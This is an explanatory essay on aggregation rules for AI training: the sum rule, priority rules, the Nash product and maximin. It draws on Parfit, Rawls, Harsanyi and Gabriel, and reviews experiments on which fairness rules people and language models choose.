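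The sum rule's main attraction is its impartiality, since a unit of wellbeing seems just as good whoever receives it. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, rejects utilitarianism but calls its beliefs plausible, and cites Thomas Nagel, another non-utilitarian, who wrote that "everyone counts the same". On this view, a developer who doubles the weight of minority users' wellbeing treats the same good as half as valuable when a majority user gets it. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a sum from conditions on rational choice under uncertainty, gives utilitarians a more formal argument.

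The sum rule also favors the badly off more than it appears to, because resources usually do more good for people who have little. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes this as an important utilitarian reason to aim for equality of resources. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. An extra dollar then does ten times as much good for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $100,000, so the sum rule values it ten times as much. A priority rule also gives extra weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off. If the poorer person's wellbeing is 30 and the richer person's is 60, the Nash product doubles the ratio from ten to twenty.

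Some of the appeal of priority rules probably comes from confusing how much a resource helps someone with how much that person's wellbeing should count. A strict utilitarian can think that $100 matters more to a poor user than to a rich one, because it can add more to the poor user's wellbeing. The rules disagree only about how to weigh equal gains in wellbeing, after the developer has accounted for how much money, time and information help different people.

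Parfit notes, however, that resources sometimes do more for people who are already well off. A chatbot feature that requires long, precise instructions may mostly help confident, well-educated writers. If they would gain more in total than everyone else would from a simpler chatbot, then under the sum rule the developer should build that feature first. A prioritarian can object to this choice even if the utilitarian has calculated the gains correctly.

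### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave an extreme example of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Under the sum rule, everyone should sacrifice themselves to feed it.

The other rules treat the monster very differently. Suppose developers have 100 hours of work to divide between an ordinary user and the monster, who both start at zero wellbeing. Each hour adds 1 unit to the ordinary user's wellbeing or 100 units to the monster's.

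| Rule | Monster's share of the hours |
|---|---|
| Sum rule | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 99% |
| γ = 1 (Nash product) | 50% |
| γ = 2 | 9% |
| Maximin | 1% |

The Nash product (γ = 1) divides the hours equally, however efficiently each user turns them into wellbeing. When γ is lower, users who are easier to help get more hours, and when it is higher, they get fewer. Maximin, the opposite extreme from the sum rule, leaves both users at about 99, for a total of 198, when the sum rule could have produced 10,000. Anyone who rejects the sum rule because of the monster should also consider that loss.

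Utilitarians usually reply that no such being exists, and that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a level of wellbeing we can't imagine. This reply is fairly good for real people but weaker as a defence of a training method, because a user can look like a utility monster if they exaggerate or if the reward model puts their scores on too large a scale. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, use the term "fanaticism" for the sum's bias towards the strong opinions of small groups. But the same bias protects a minority with a great deal at stake, as in the earlier housing aid example, so whether it is a fault depends on whether the measured stakes are real.

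With a very large number of users, the reverse of Nozick's worry is more realistic. If a million users at 80 each gain a thousandth of a unit, total wellbeing rises by 1,000, which outweighs ruining one person's life. A mild priority rule such as the Nash product doesn't prevent this, because the million tiny gains add 12.5 to the sum of logarithms, while one user's fall from 20 to 1 subtracts only 3. At γ = 2, the loss outweighs the gains of a million users but not those of ten million. Maximin avoids the problem at any scale because it doesn't add up gains.

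### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians go wrong in such cases by extending reasoning about one life to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. A person who endures a painful operation for better health later is compensated, because the same person has the pain and the benefit. The majority's 80 under policy A does not compensate the minority users, who are at 20.

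A utilitarian can answer that every available choice leaves somebody uncompensated. Moving from A to B takes 6 points from each majority user with nothing in return, and moving from B to C takes another 29. A ban on uncompensated losses would rule out each of the three policies whenever either of the others was available. The utilitarian can also deny treating society as one big person. They add up people's wellbeing because each person matters, without claiming that the winners' gains compensate the losers.

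I think this reply succeeds against the idea that one person's gain can never justify another's loss, but Rawls needs only the claim that it matters who bears a loss and how badly off they already are. That claim counts against the sum rule, but it is too general to favor either maximin or the priority rules over the other.

### Priority without levelling down

One way to care about who bears the losses is to value equality, which Parfit distinguished in a 1991 lecture from giving priority to the worse off. The two views differ when inequality disappears without benefiting anyone. Suppose a fault in policy A lowered the majority users' wellbeing from 80 to 20 and left the minority users where they were. People who think inequality is bad in itself must accept that this outcome is better in one respect, even if they think it is worse overall. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.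 His example is blinding everyone who can see, which would remove the inequality between them and the blind.

The priority view avoids the objection because it weights benefits by people's absolute levels. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a user at 20 matters more because 20 is low, and would matter just as much if nobody were at 80. When the majority users fall to 20, the change is a pure loss under every priority rule with a finite γ, as it is under the sum rule. Plain maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because the lowest level is 20 in both, so its defenders need leximin to explain what went wrong.

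Developers can easily end up levelling down. If they train a reward model only to close the gap in accuracy between two groups, they can succeed by making it less accurate for the better-served group. A priority rule gives them no reason to accept that solution.

Some egalitarians accept the conclusion of the levelling-down objection. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, although equality is not all that matters. Egalitarians can also point out that many people think it good for murderers to get the punishment they deserve, even if this benefits nobody. If deserved punishment can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

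The priority view can also explain many judgements that seem to be about equality. Parfit imagines a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either half the people are at 100 and the other half at 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the second outcome can say that the 40 points gained by the worse off matter more than the 60 lost by the better off. They can't appeal to envy or domination, because neither half knows that the other exists. In the γ family, preferring the equal world requires a γ above about 1.2, so the Nash product narrowly favours the unequal one.

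*Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O’Brien, 2026) discusses a case in which the priority view gives the intuitive ranking and egalitarianism seems unable to. The case comes from Michael Otsuka, one of the priority view's best-known critics.

#### Is the extra weight already in the numbers?

Other critics doubt that the priority view makes sense. They suggest that if a benefit to a badly off person does more to improve the outcome, it may simply be a larger benefit. The square-root rule would then be the sum rule applied to a better measure of wellbeing.

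Parfit believes this objection can be answered but doesn't try to answer it in the 2012 paper. He points out that it would also undermine egalitarianism, since egalitarians also think a smaller benefit can do more good if it goes to someone worse off. A developer can separate the size of a benefit from how much it matters if the measure of wellbeing has an independent basis, such as years of healthy life or hours without pain. An extra year of healthy life can be an equal benefit to two people and still matter more for one of them. If the numbers come only from judgements about which outcomes are better overall, the developer will find it much harder to say what γ adds and risks counting the same concern twice.

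### One person facing a risk

The priority rule gives more weight to benefits at lower levels of wellbeing, even when a choice affects only one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that this is a mistake. In their main case, a young adult learns that she will soon develop either a slight impairment, which makes it difficult to walk more than 2 km, or a very severe one. The two are equally likely, and she can be treated for only one, before she knows which she will get. If the treatments would benefit her equally, it seems reasonable for her, or a stranger choosing on her behalf, to be indifferent between them. A prioritarian stranger would have to favour the treatment for the severe impairment.

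Now suppose there are two groups of people, and the stranger knows which group will develop which impairment. Here it does seem right to favour the people who will be severely impaired. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the priority view can't explain why our judgement changes, because it gives benefits the same weights in both cases. In effect, they extend Rawls's charge that utilitarians treat several people as if they were one, by arguing that prioritarians treat one person's possible futures as if they belonged to several people.

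In Parfit's numerical version of the problem, Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. We can either do something that would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or something that would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The first option gives him an expected level of 50 and the second gives him 50.5, so the second is the better bet for Tom. The square-root rule, applied to each possible outcome and averaged, favours the first by 6.71 to 6.35. This feature of ex post rules also caused trouble in an earlier section, but here Tom is the only person involved.

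#### Parfit's reply

Parfit's main reply adds a second person, Ted, who is at 80 if Tom is at 10 and at 10 if Tom is at 80. We can give 10 points to whichever of them is badly off, or 11 points to whichever is well off. Giving the 11 points again leaves both men with a higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50, but Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off. Parfit points out that Tom's chances and possible gains are exactly the same as when he was alone. If "it was a good bet for you" doesn't answer Tom's complaint when Ted is involved, Parfit finds it hard to see how it could answer the same complaint when Tom is alone.

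Otsuka and Voorhoeve could weaken their claim to one about degree. In their *Reply to Crisp*, they discuss a similar case in which nobody yet knows who will be severely impaired. They say the reason to help the worse off is weaker there than when the victims are already known, because the other treatment can be justified to each person by that person's own prospects. This seems a sensible middle position, but it gives up the sharp contrast between one person and several that made the original objection striking.

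Parfit also thinks we should be cautious with other people's lives. A patient might reasonably gamble on the treatment with the higher expected benefit, but a doctor may be wrong to take that gamble for an unconscious patient. If the patient is conscious, Parfit says, respect for their autonomy can require the doctor to give the treatment they prefer, even if the other would have a better outcome.

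This distinction is useful for a chatbot, which can often ask users about their attitude to risk. A user choosing between a safe and a risky investment should get advice that fits that attitude. It would be strange for the chatbot to recommend the safe one because its developers had chosen a high γ to protect poor users from rich ones. Developers could avoid this by letting each user's attitude to risk determine how good a gamble is for that user, and using γ only to compare different users. But this is a form of ex ante prioritarianism, and it brings back the problems with changing plans discussed earlier.

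#### A shift between one person and two

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also have an argument about conflicting interests. Suppose Jack, who is 40, can have a safe treatment that will let him live to 70 or a risky one that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. A prioritarian might think the possible gain of 20 years just outweighs the possible loss of 10. In a second case, the safe treatment lets both Jack and Jill live to 70. The risky one gives equal chances that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The gains and losses are the same size as before, but the risky treatment seems harder to justify because Jack bears all the risk and Jill gets all the possible benefit.

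Parfit replies that prioritarians can also give weight to how well off people expect to be. The risky treatment raises Jack's life expectancy to 75 in the first case but lowers it to 65 in the second. Giving extra weight to people with poor prospects can therefore explain why the gamble is acceptable for Jack alone but not at Jack's expense. The reply works but complicates the theory, because a developer would have to choose one weighting for people's prospects, another for their actual wellbeing, and a way to combine the two.

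*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) argues that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter adds that it at most disregards the unity of each individual's life, which doesn't straightforwardly count against a view about distributive justice. On this reading, the priority view isn't meant to cover the one-person case. This is probably the best defence for a developer, who has to divide benefits among many users.

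Parfit uses his last example against egalitarians. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The second contains more suffering in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. The priority view can explain this judgment because each of the fifteen people is so much worse off, but a concern for equality can't, because there is no inequality within either hell.

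### Is every value of γ arbitrary?

Parfit admits that the priority view doesn't specify how much priority to give to the worse off, and says "we must simply use our judgement." Critics think this makes the view too vague to guide anyone. A training objective also needs a specific number, so a developer has to choose one.

Judgements about particular cases can at least narrow the range of γ. In Nagel's case of the two children, described in the first section, someone who favours moving to the city needs a γ above about 1.9, while preferring policy B to policy C requires a γ below about 9.5. A person who holds both views has ruled out the sum rule, the Nash product and maximin.

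The remaining range of γ is very wide. At policy A, a minority user's welfare gets about 14 times the weight of a majority user's at γ = 1.9 and more than 500,000 times at γ = 9.5. Yet B is the best of the three policies throughout the range, so people who disagree widely about γ can still agree that B is best. The method also assumes that the numbers in Nagel's case and the running example share a scale and a zero point, which is far from obvious.

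Choosing γ = 0 is open to the same charge. The sum rule is more precise than "some priority to the worse off", but that isn't a reason to believe it. A utilitarian has to argue that the extra weight for the worse off should be exactly zero, and the argument from equal concern justifies this only to people who already think that equal gains matter equally.

### Rawls's choice behind the veil

Maximin's best-known defence comes from Rawls. He asks which principles people would agree on for their society in an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" where they don't know their own class, talents or aims in life. Each person cares about their own prospects, but they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage, so they have to consider everyone's.

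Rawls doesn't claim that people should always prepare for the worst. He gives three conditions that make it reasonable to judge each option by its worst result:

1. The people choosing have no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
3. The other options could have results that they could hardly accept.

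Rawls argues that the original position comes close to meeting the conditions for using maximin. The parties make a single choice that affects their whole lives, and a utilitarian society might sacrifice some people's basic liberties to benefit others. They would therefore guarantee equal liberties and fair opportunities first, then adopt the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

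These conditions give little support to policy C. Moving from B to C raises two people by 4 points each and lowers eight by 29 each. C guarantees a level of 40, but most users would be at 74 under B, so there is a lot to gain above the minimum and the second condition fails. The third also fails, because the worst level under B is 36, which can hardly be intolerable if 40 is acceptable. The first holds only if the veil also hides the fact that eight of the ten users belong to the majority.

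The conditions give more support for moving from A to B. If 20 means losing one's home and 36 means keeping it, someone might refuse to risk the worst outcome under A, and B avoids it while lowering the majority's wellbeing by only 6 points. Rawls's reasoning may therefore support a secure minimum in this example without supporting the further sacrifices that maximin requires.

### Harsanyi's critique

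Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepts the idea of choosing without knowing one's place in society, which he had used himself in the 1950s, but rejects maximin as the way to choose. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago to take the better job, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi adds that anyone who always followed the rule could never cross a street.

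He objects that maximin lets a very unlikely possibility control the whole decision. When there are many users, one person's wellbeing can control it in a similar way. If one policy puts 999,999 people at a wellbeing level of 74 and one person at 39, and another puts all million at 40, maximin chooses the second.

Harsanyi thinks people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected wellbeing. In the running example, they would choose A, which is also the better option under the sum rule. If someone objected that life at 20 is too terrible to risk, Harsanyi could reply that such a life should then be scored lower than 20. If minority users scored below 12 under A, B would be the better option under the sum rule.

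Harsanyi also tests the difference principle with a case in which a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the principle requires giving it to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do far more good for the other. He makes the same point about a society that could pay either for a gifted student's mathematical education or for training that would barely help a severely disabled person. In a larger society, the principle would require paying for a very expensive treatment that would barely help one such person, even if that meant many others went without higher education.

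#### Rawls's answer

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already separated maximin as a principle of fairness from maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". He meant his reasons for the fairness principle to be completely independent of the decision rule. If they are, the New York job example has no bearing on justice. Rawls also said that the principle isn't meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

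One of Rawls's independent reasons for favouring the worst off is what he calls the strains of commitment. People who agree to a principle must be able to live by it whatever position they turn out to have. It is a lot to ask people at the bottom to accept even worse prospects so that those above them can have more. The better off have less reason to complain about a rule that favours the worst off, since they remain better off.

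This is a good argument against A but a much less convincing one for C. The majority users would each have to give up 29 points so that two people can gain 4, and it isn't clear why their commitment should survive that strain. Harsanyi's example of the expensive treatment also concerns a whole society and its education system, so Rawls can't dismiss it as a small-scale decision.

Rawls also argues that such lopsided choices are unlikely to arise in a just society, because the fortunes of different groups are closely connected. A policy that greatly benefits the better off will usually leave something to share with the worst off. Harsanyi partly agrees, since he expects the two theories to have similar implications in most situations, but he replies that only the cases where they differ can show which is better. One trial in the previous section seemed to show such a lopsided exchange, and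 the training procedure doesn't guarantee that groups' fortunes will be closely connected.

Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Rawls thought utilitarians violate it by giving up one person's interests for the greater benefit of others. Harsanyi objected that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to isn't the same as using them. Even if it were, he added, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would also treat everyone else as a means. This last objection seems right against a rule that chooses C.

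#### What is wrong with Harsanyi's alternative?

Harsanyi's case against maximin is stronger than his case for the sum rule, which depends mostly on his assumption that people have an equal chance of being anyone. He says this assumption can be read either as a principle for assigning probabilities when we have no evidence or, in a footnote, as a purely moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight. On the second reading, he assumes much of what a prioritarian denies.

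Parfit similarly objects that the veil itself leads to utilitarian conclusions because it combines self-interest with impartiality, which is roughly what utilitarianism is. Suppose a minority user at 20 objects to policy A, and the developer replies that she would have chosen A given an equal chance of being any of the ten users. She never had that chance, and Parfit agrees with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that this kind of reply isn't good enough. He suggests asking instead which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

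A simple version of that test compares the largest individual losses. A minority user loses 16 points under A compared with B, while a majority user loses 6 under B compared with A. A majority user loses 29 under C compared with B, while a minority user loses 4 under B compared with C. The test therefore favors B, whose largest individual loss is the smallest, and it doesn't need a value of γ. Its weakness is that it ignores how many people lose. It would favor sparing one person a loss of 16 even if a million others each lost 15 as a result.

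### Does Rawls's argument reach AI systems?

In an appendix to his lecture, Parfit lists three limits on Rawls's difference principle. It governs only the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. It applies only together with the principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity. It concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not the worst-off individual. A company's decision about how a chatbot should phrase its replies seems far outside this scope.

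Rawls also measures people's positions by primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He chose them because people need them whatever else they want, and because a society can compare them without judging how happy anyone is. In the earlier example of three chatbot users, a Rawlsian would be concerned about Rosa, who has been poor since childhood. A training method that maximises the lowest reward would instead favour the prosperous Paula, whom the chatbot helps least. Rawls's argument for maximin therefore can't be used to justify such methods, even though they use the same formula.

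Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes the best-known case for extending Rawls to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that society's basic structure consists of combined social and technical systems, and that AI increasingly shapes how they operate. He concludes that AI used in these systems should meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to its effects on the worst off.

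Gabriel's argument is persuasive for an AI system that helps decide who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment, because those decisions directly affect people's liberties and income. It is less persuasive for a chatbot that writes birthday poems. The same person may use a general-purpose chatbot to apply for housing aid and to choose a film, so the argument could require special care for poor users on the first task without requiring maximin for every reply.

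Ulrik Franke's *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024) raises a problem even for the important cases. The difference principle applies to society as a whole, but following it in each separate decision doesn't guarantee that society will satisfy it. For example, if developers improve the chatbot for Paula because she gets the least from it, they follow maximin within their product but move effort away from Rosa, who has the worst life. To apply Rawls properly, they would need to know how the chatbot interacts with schools, taxes and the job market, and no single company controls those.

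In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because it also affects other people, and people disagree about values. They think developers must be able to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects, so they propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process.

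Their proposal leaves the choice between the sum, priority and maximin rules to the people affected, which avoids having a company impose its own value of γ on everyone. But the designers of a fair process also have to decide how much influence each participant gets. If ten users vote on the three policies, the eight majority users can choose A, whereas if the two groups have equal say, the minority can block it. The designers therefore face a version of the original question before anyone has discussed which welfare rule to use.

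## Which rule do people choose when asked?

Gabriel and Keeling propose letting the people affected choose the principles. Researchers have tried this on a small scale by asking members of the public to choose between the sum rule and alternatives. Most participants reject the pure sum, but maximin also gets little support in the experiments that offer a middle option.

### Choosing the best compromise

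Moore and colleagues asked Americans to advise an imaginary health department. Each question listed how much each of three proposals would benefit each of three equal-sized groups. The benefits were dollars off a medical visit, fewer days of waiting, fewer minutes of travel or extra years of life. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

In the main set of questions, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. In one example, the first proposal would save one group $51 per visit and the other two $1 each. The second would save one group $1 and the other two $101 each, and the third would save every group $51. The sum rule favours the second proposal, which saves a total of $203, compared with $153 for the third. The Nash product favours the third, because 51 × 51 × 51 is about 133,000 and 1 × 101 × 101 is about 10,000.

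The researchers used 18 combinations of benefits on which the two rules disagreed. They also included combinations on which the rules agreed, to check that participants understood the task. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw an area chart, a volume chart, or both. In the area chart, the proposal with the largest total covered the largest area. The volume chart drew each proposal as a box whose length, width and height were the benefits to the three groups, so its volume was their product. Each condition had 102 participants, who answered four questions each.

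| What participants saw | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every cell. Participants who saw charts clearly favoured the Nash product. Moore and colleagues call the preference weak among those who saw only numbers, although this group still chose the Nash product's option three times as often as the sum's. The bigger problem is that when the rules agreed on an option, only 42% of this group chose it, so many had probably not worked out what the proposals involved.

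#### Two possible biases

The volume chart can't explain people's support for the Nash product. It draws that rule's choice as the biggest box, but the Nash product did better with the area chart, which gives the same advantage to the sum. The charts could still have had some influence, because everyone, including the people who later saw neither kind, first had to pass a test on reading both. Only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the test passed, so the participants were also unusually good with charts.

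The word "compromise" is a more serious concern. In ordinary English, a compromise gives something to every side, and a proposal that saves one group $1 and the others $101 barely qualifies. A committed utilitarian could think that proposal was best and still say that equal savings were the better compromise. The study did not test "best" or "fairest" in place of "compromise", so it is unclear how much of the preference comes from the wording.

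#### What the answers reveal about γ

Benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the Nash product can disagree only when one proposal gives all three groups 51 and another gives one group 1 and the other two 101. In that case the Nash product favours the equal proposal, but so do maximin and every priority rule with γ above about 0.47. Participants who chose the equal proposal might have been following any of these rules, or might have liked equal shares.

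Choosing the equal proposal takes 2 units from the better-off groups for every unit the worst-off group gains. That ratio is close to the 1.5 in the move from policy A to policy B, and far below the 29 in the move from B to C.

Moore and colleagues also tested a more varied set of questions, with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101, and found the same general preference. They report a strong preference for the Nash product over maximin too. That finding must come mostly from the varied set. In the main set, any proposal with a minimum of 51 has a larger product than any with a minimum of 1, so the two rules could differ only when proposals tied under maximin.

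Another comparison was with a sum adjusted for inequality, which scores a proposal as

(1 − α) × average benefit − α × average gap between groups.

The adjusted sum uses a number α between 0 and 1. At 0 it is the sum rule, and at 1 only the gaps between people count. Participants preferred the Nash product's choice wherever it differed from the adjusted sum's. But at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the two rules picked the same proposal in every question in the main set, so a mild dislike of inequality explains those answers as well as the Nash product does.

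A utilitarian could also reply that the equal proposal may produce more total wellbeing, since the questions stated benefits in dollars, days, minutes and years rather than units of wellbeing. It does so if the second 50 units of a benefit are worth less than half as much to people as the first 50. That condition seems doubtful for $50 off a medical visit but quite plausible for an extra fifty years of life.

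The questions also gave no information about how well off the groups already were. The answers show how people divide new benefits between groups that could be equally prosperous, which is different from giving priority to the disadvantaged.

The choice between the two rules may rarely matter. Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets, including a large survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, and the rules led to different choices in fewer than 2% of cases in each. (The paper's table lists 15% for the largest dataset, but its counts of 1,521 out of 98,694 come to 1.5%.) The researchers treat these figures as rough because they depend heavily on how the data were converted into utilities.

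### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people in Britain to choose a rule for an AI system. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from fields of different density, and was told that a bigger harvest would earn a bigger bonus. An AI assistant could add to some players' harvests. In most of the studies, the other three players were bots that participants believed were people.

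The participant had to choose one of two principles for the assistant. The first was to "collect as many trees as possible", which sent the assistant to the densest fields. The second was to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. The paper calls the second principle prioritarian, but its methods section defines it as maximising the minimum outcome, which this report calls maximin.

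Some participants knew which field they had when they chose. The others chose first and learned their field afterwards, which put them behind a simple version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of participants making that choice from 40% to 63%.

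| Study | People recruited | Version of the task | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with a moving character | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test, leaving 2,101 of the 2,508 participants. They report that most participants behind the veil chose to help the least advantaged. The first odds ratio is very imprecise (confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies better indicate the size of the effect.

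Study 5 replaced the descriptions of the principles with letters, but participants could still see charts of who would get what. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they reason morally about it. Another explanation is that the descriptions had partly swayed people's choices, since "most disadvantaged" invites sympathy and "as many trees as possible" doesn't. The study was also fairly small, so it may have missed a modest effect.

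#### Fairness or insurance?

People behind a veil might help the worst off because they think it is fair, or because they fear being in that position themselves. Weidinger and colleagues favour the first explanation. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitude to risk for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who helped the worst off out of caution could easily describe the choice as fair.

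Study 4 makes the insurance explanation more plausible. Participants knew that nobody else would gain or lose from the assistant's work, yet those behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst off. They might have been protecting their own bonus, or acting fairly out of habit even though it served no purpose here. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their choice affected others than when it affected only themselves, which suggests that caution is only part of the explanation.

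The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. For some people, the principle they first chose had benefited them but would no longer do so. Among these people in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off stuck with that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, only 29% of people who chose behind the veil and 33% of people who knew their position stuck with it.

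This difference could have arisen even if the veil made nobody more committed. People who knew they had a sparse field had a selfish reason to choose help for the disadvantaged, and the same reason would lead them to switch when they got a dense one. People who made that choice behind the veil were more likely to believe in it.

### A high average with a floor

Weidinger and colleagues offered only the two extremes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes earlier experiments in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland that offered a wider choice. Groups, typically of five people, discussed how a society should distribute income and then voted by secret ballot. They could choose the highest minimum income, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom.

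The choice affected participants' pay. The experimenters used the group's principle to select an income distribution, then randomly assigned each member a place in it. In most of the experiments the group had to be unanimous. If it couldn't agree, the experimenters selected the distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about three in four chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and only one chose to maximise the minimum. The pattern was similar in all four places, even though Poland was under communist rule at the time. In their discussions, participants worried about people going hungry but also thought that a very high floor would discourage work. One participant liked combining a floor with the highest average because "you're not going to walk away empty" and you could still earn more.

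Later papers summarise these results differently. Moore and colleagues liken Frohlich's work to a study in which people preferred a strictly utilitarian approach to maximin, while Weidinger and colleagues describe it as support for hybrid principles. The second description is more accurate because, although ten groups chose to maximise the average and only one chose to maximise the minimum, most groups wanted neither rule on its own.

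These groups favoured a floor that works like the one Wojtowicz and colleagues describe for AI training. In the running example, raising that floor slightly caused a large loss for the majority. Agreeing to have a floor therefore settles little until the group also sets its level, just as agreeing to give priority to the worse off leaves the value of γ undecided.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups disagreed about how high to set the income floor. In the three North American locations, the average floor was between about $10,000 and $11,300 a year, slightly above a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. In Poland, it was nearly $20,000. Within Maryland alone, the standard deviation was about $3,900. Two groups could therefore have voted for the same principle even if one wanted almost no redistribution and the other wanted a great deal.

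These floors also applied to income. A utilitarian who thinks that money does more good for poor people would probably accept an income floor, so the vote doesn't show that participants rejected maximizing total wellbeing. One of their main reasons for keeping the floor low was that a higher one might make people work less. This concern has little relevance to a chatbot, because guaranteeing poor users good answers is unlikely to make anyone work less. However, improving those answers could still make other users' answers worse.

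The worst off may have done so much better in Weidinger and colleagues' studies because participants had different options. Someone who wanted a decent minimum and a high total would have voted for a floor in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments. In Weidinger and colleagues' studies, which offered only the two extremes, the same person might well have told the assistant to help the disadvantaged. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing hybrid principles next.

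### How language models answer

Moore and colleagues also asked several language models their questions, replacing the charts with written calculations of the sum, the product or both. When the two rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the option that maximised the Nash product 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the condition, and never chose the one that maximised the sum. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave very similar results. Both models favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did.

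The models did much worse when the rules agreed. GPT-4 picked the option both rules favoured only 40% to 45% of the time, or 65% when it had read only the product calculation. It could calculate sums and products well enough when asked directly. One possible explanation is that the models looked for the most even division. That approach would match the Nash product on the main set's questions where the rules disagree, because the Nash choice there always gives everyone 51, but it would work poorly on the other questions.

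In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 a harder task. The models had to come up with their own fair division of a few indivisible goods, sometimes along with money, between people who valued them differently. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study by Herreiner and Puppe.

The rules can lead to different allocations in such a task. In an example from the paper, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The allocation with the largest total is worth 80 to the first person and 40 to the second. The maximin allocation is worth 45 and 65. An equal allocation, worth 35 to each, is a case of levelling down, because it throws away one of the goods and leaves both people worse off than under maximin.

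People in the earlier study often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did unless that division was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. The models used maximin mainly to choose between envy-free divisions. When the researchers didn't explicitly ask for fairness, all four models tended to maximise the total.

The result changed when the models chose from a list of possible divisions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then consistently picked the most equal one. Hosseini and Khanna suggest that constructing a fair division may require more complex reasoning than recognising one. This could also help explain GPT-4's strong preference for equal shares in Moore and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the options.

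Developers should therefore be careful about testing a model's sense of fairness with multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the equal option from a list may still maximise the total when asked to draw up a budget or a rota. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently, but it is worth testing whether any model produces the same kind of division that it picks from a list.

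### What can popular choices justify?

The experiments are most useful for predicting whether people would accept a rule. A company that announced a pure sum rule would probably have to explain to many users why a small group should get almost nothing, while one that announced maximin would face the objections that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups raised. Weidinger and colleagues add that aligning AI with stable preferences is practical because developers would not have to keep changing the rule.

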